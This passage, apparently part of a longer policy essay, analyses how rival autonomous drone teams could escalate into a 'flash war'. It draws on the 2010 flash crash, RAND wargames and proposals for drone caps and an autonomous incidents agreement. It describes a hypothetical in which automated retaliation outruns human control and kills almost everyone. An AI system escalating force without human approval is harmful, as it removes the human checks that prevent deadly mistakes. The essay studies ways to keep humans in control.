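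The numbers grow because each response is larger than the move that prompted it. If Red sent only one drone for every four that Blue added, it would not react to Blue's third drone. Blue's engineers might have tested their rule against a hypothetical Red like this and found no problem. Small differences in the wording of the orders also matter. If both teams had orders to match the rival's number of drones at the reef, Red would send one more and the exchange would end at three each.

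A cap on the number of drones a team may commit without a person's approval stops the growth whatever the other side's rule is, even if only one side has a cap. If Blue has one, Red also stops, because Red adds drones only in response to Blue's increases. Blue is then outnumbered ten to six, and its commander may be tempted to approve more drones, but a person would at least make that decision. Like a limit on expected deaths, the cap can fail in a network partition.

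*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical, extreme case of the same mechanism. Millions of drones guard hostile borders and attack automatically when the other side crosses a line. Each attack crosses another line, until a global war kills almost everyone. The scenario assumes that governments have automated nearly all their responses, including the largest, so it is better read as a warning against such automation than as a forecast.

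### The comparison with the stock market

Scharre's main evidence that competing software can behave this way comes from finance. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% within minutes. US regulators traced the start of this "flash crash" to a program that completed a large sale in 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours. High-frequency trading programs reacted to the sale, and prices fell. Scharre asks whether armed forces could accidentally start a "flash war" in a similar way.

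The cause of the crash is disputed, though. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator held him at least partly responsible. Independent researchers found several causes. Scharre concludes only that automated trading made the crash worse. If manipulation did play a part, robot teams may be vulnerable to it too, because a rival who has learned how a team reacts could provoke it on purpose.

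Markets have a regulator that everyone must obey, but in war, Scharre writes, there is no arbiter to call "time out". After the 2010 crash, US regulators introduced "circuit breakers", which halt trading when a price moves too fast, and more than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. Exchanges also cancelled many of the most extreme trades from the crash, but nobody can cancel a strike that has killed people. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes circuit breakers for military AI, and the cap at the reef is a simple one, but each side has to build its own and cannot make the other side stop.

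Travel time also makes a flash war less likely. Trading programs react within milliseconds, but a drone moving at 50 km/h needs 12 minutes to cover 10 km. Officers therefore have time that traders did not have, unless the patrols are already within range of each other or carry fast missiles.

### What exercises have found

The most relevant wargame comes from RAND, a US research organisation. RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), an interview with the lead researcher, Yuna Wong, describes a scenario in which China is the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and every side has AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether machine-speed decisions would make a crisis escalate just as fast.

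RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Wong and colleagues, reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to show resolve, which is worrying because it could remove human checks when a crisis makes them most important. A rival might not even recognize this signal, because it cannot readily verify whether a vehicle is under remote control or acting autonomously, according to CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by Thomas Shugart.

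Wong and colleagues found that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, although allies may not see a switch to uncrewed systems as a sign of weaker commitment. They expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends playing more scenarios. A single game can show that people find a chain of events plausible, but not how often it would happen. The machines in a wargame also behave as the designers and players expect them to, so the game can't show how real allocation software would react.

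Few other exercises address the same question. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) put remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles into a tabletop game, but it studied how well they fought in company-sized battles, not whether a conflict would spread. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) had AI players run two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The states made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, which surprised the researchers. Because the AI players replaced governments rather than patrols, the result is little evidence of how two robot teams at a reef would behave.

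The case for a flash war still rests on comparisons, games and reasoning about rules, though real cases would be better evidence. In 2018 *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, noted the lack of historical data on how such weapons affect crises. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Scharre, mentions escalatory incidents with drones in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz. It presents growing autonomy as a possible future complication in such encounters, not as the cause of these incidents.

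### Why a clash might stay small

Commanders have good reasons to keep tight control of their teams near a rival. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that senior US officers strongly believe people should stay in control, and that a war too fast for people to direct may be several decades away. According to Shugart, Chinese military doctrine also stresses keeping "effective control" in a crisis. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a human crew can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while software follows its programming even when the rules no longer make sense. Commanders who understand this will probably give the software less freedom at the reef than in open battle. However, jamming may cut the link they use to control the team.

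States may also find it easier to accept the loss of a machine than a death. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft collided with a US Reaper drone over the Black Sea, causing it to crash, and this did not lead to fighting either. Shugart suggests that uncrewed vehicles could serve as a stabilising "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, a way to respond without putting lives at stake. But states may take more risks when they expect to lose only machines. Two governments that would never let crewed ships ram each other might accept regular collisions between drones, and one of those drones could eventually hit a ship with people on board.

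The speed of a clash does not alone determine whether a war widens. At the reef, the drones could destroy each other in ten minutes, and both governments would still have to choose what to do next. Horowitz and Scharre accept that in most cases people would decide how to respond to an incident. Shugart notes that few major wars have grown out of accidental encounters.

His own analysis also contains the best counterargument. In a naval war fought with missiles, the side that attacks effectively first has a large advantage, and China's armed forces plan to strike suddenly. If a government sees 23 enemy drones gather in four minutes, it may fear that an attack has begun and that it will lose the war if it waits. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) applies this reasoning to nuclear weapons, where fear of a quick defeat could push a state to escalate sooner, but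 adds that autonomous systems could also help states buy time. Whether a clash between drones escalates therefore depends heavily on what else is within range. Leaders have time to think if it happens far from any fleet, but they might not if it happens beside two missile-armed fleets.

A clash may also continue after a ceasefire, because nobody can notify a vehicle that has no radio contact. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to the Battle of New Orleans in 1815, which British and American troops fought after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty.

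### Rules between adversaries

The UN talks concern what each state may do with its own weapons, so rules for encounters would need a separate agreement. Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. In the 1972 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, arranged to inform each other about ship movements and set up regular consultations. They also forbade crews to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships. Shugart credits the agreement with making collisions rarer and less severe, although Soviet warships still shouldered American ones in the 1980s.

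The new version would set rules for how autonomous vehicles behave when they meet. States could give notice before sending them into disputed areas and use a hotline when something went wrong. They could also close some areas to autonomous vehicles. But the most dangerous areas are the disputed ones, and a government may fear that keeping its vehicles out would weaken its claim.

Horowitz and Scharre also suggest a "shoot-second" rule, under which a vehicle fires only if someone has fired at it. If every vehicle follows this rule and interprets events correctly, no vehicle fires first. But suppose a Blue drone mistakes a collision for an attack and fires. Red's drones fire back, as the rule allows, and each team's log records the other side as the attacker. A limit on how many shots a team may fire without approval would contain such a mistake, much as the cap on drones limits their number.

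To follow any of these rules, vehicles would have to recognise each other's signals. These include lights and markings, the identity broadcasts that ships and aircraft already use, and warnings on an agreed radio frequency. Shugart recommends a signal that a state has lost control of a vehicle, so that a rival can treat its strange behaviour as a fault and not as a threat. He also sorts the facts that rivals might want to exchange by whether they can check them:

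| What a rival would like to know | Can it check? |
|---|---|
| Whether the vehicle is armed | Sometimes, by looking |
| Its position, speed and behaviour in routine encounters | Yes, if sensors can detect it |
| Its lights, markings and broadcasts | Yes, by eye or against other sensor data |
| Whether a person or software controls it | Not readily |
| When its rules allow it to fire | Not readily |
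| How many vehicles are in the area | Not readily, because many are small and hard to detect |

The most useful promises are hard to verify. A rival can see that a vehicle has held its fire so far, but not what it will do when someone shoots at it. The rival may also be unable to count drones accurately enough to confirm that a team has kept to a cap. A state could also send false signals, such as marking a remotely piloted drone as autonomous to make others keep their distance. And states break rules that put them at too great a disadvantage. In the First World War, submarines had to surface and expose themselves to attack to follow the existing law on attacking merchant ships, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare.

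Shugart therefore recommends that the United States and its allies first declare rules for their own vehicles, with the right to suspend them. They could then negotiate a few basic measures with China, and later a longer list that includes shared radio frequencies, a ban on blinding each other's navigation sensors and a ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that participants in a tabletop exercise by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, concluded that such rules would be worth adopting even if China refused them or cheated. The reef example shows how one side's rules can help, since Blue's cap stopped the growth without Red's cooperation. Shugart cautions that either side might set the rules aside in a full crisis, and he thinks they probably would not have prevented the Black Sea collision.

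*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports that sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, but it lists an autonomous incidents agreement only as something states could add. There has been little research on such an agreement. The charity Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether one was feasible, and an expert workshop followed. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, one participant believed that people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems that day than in all the time before.
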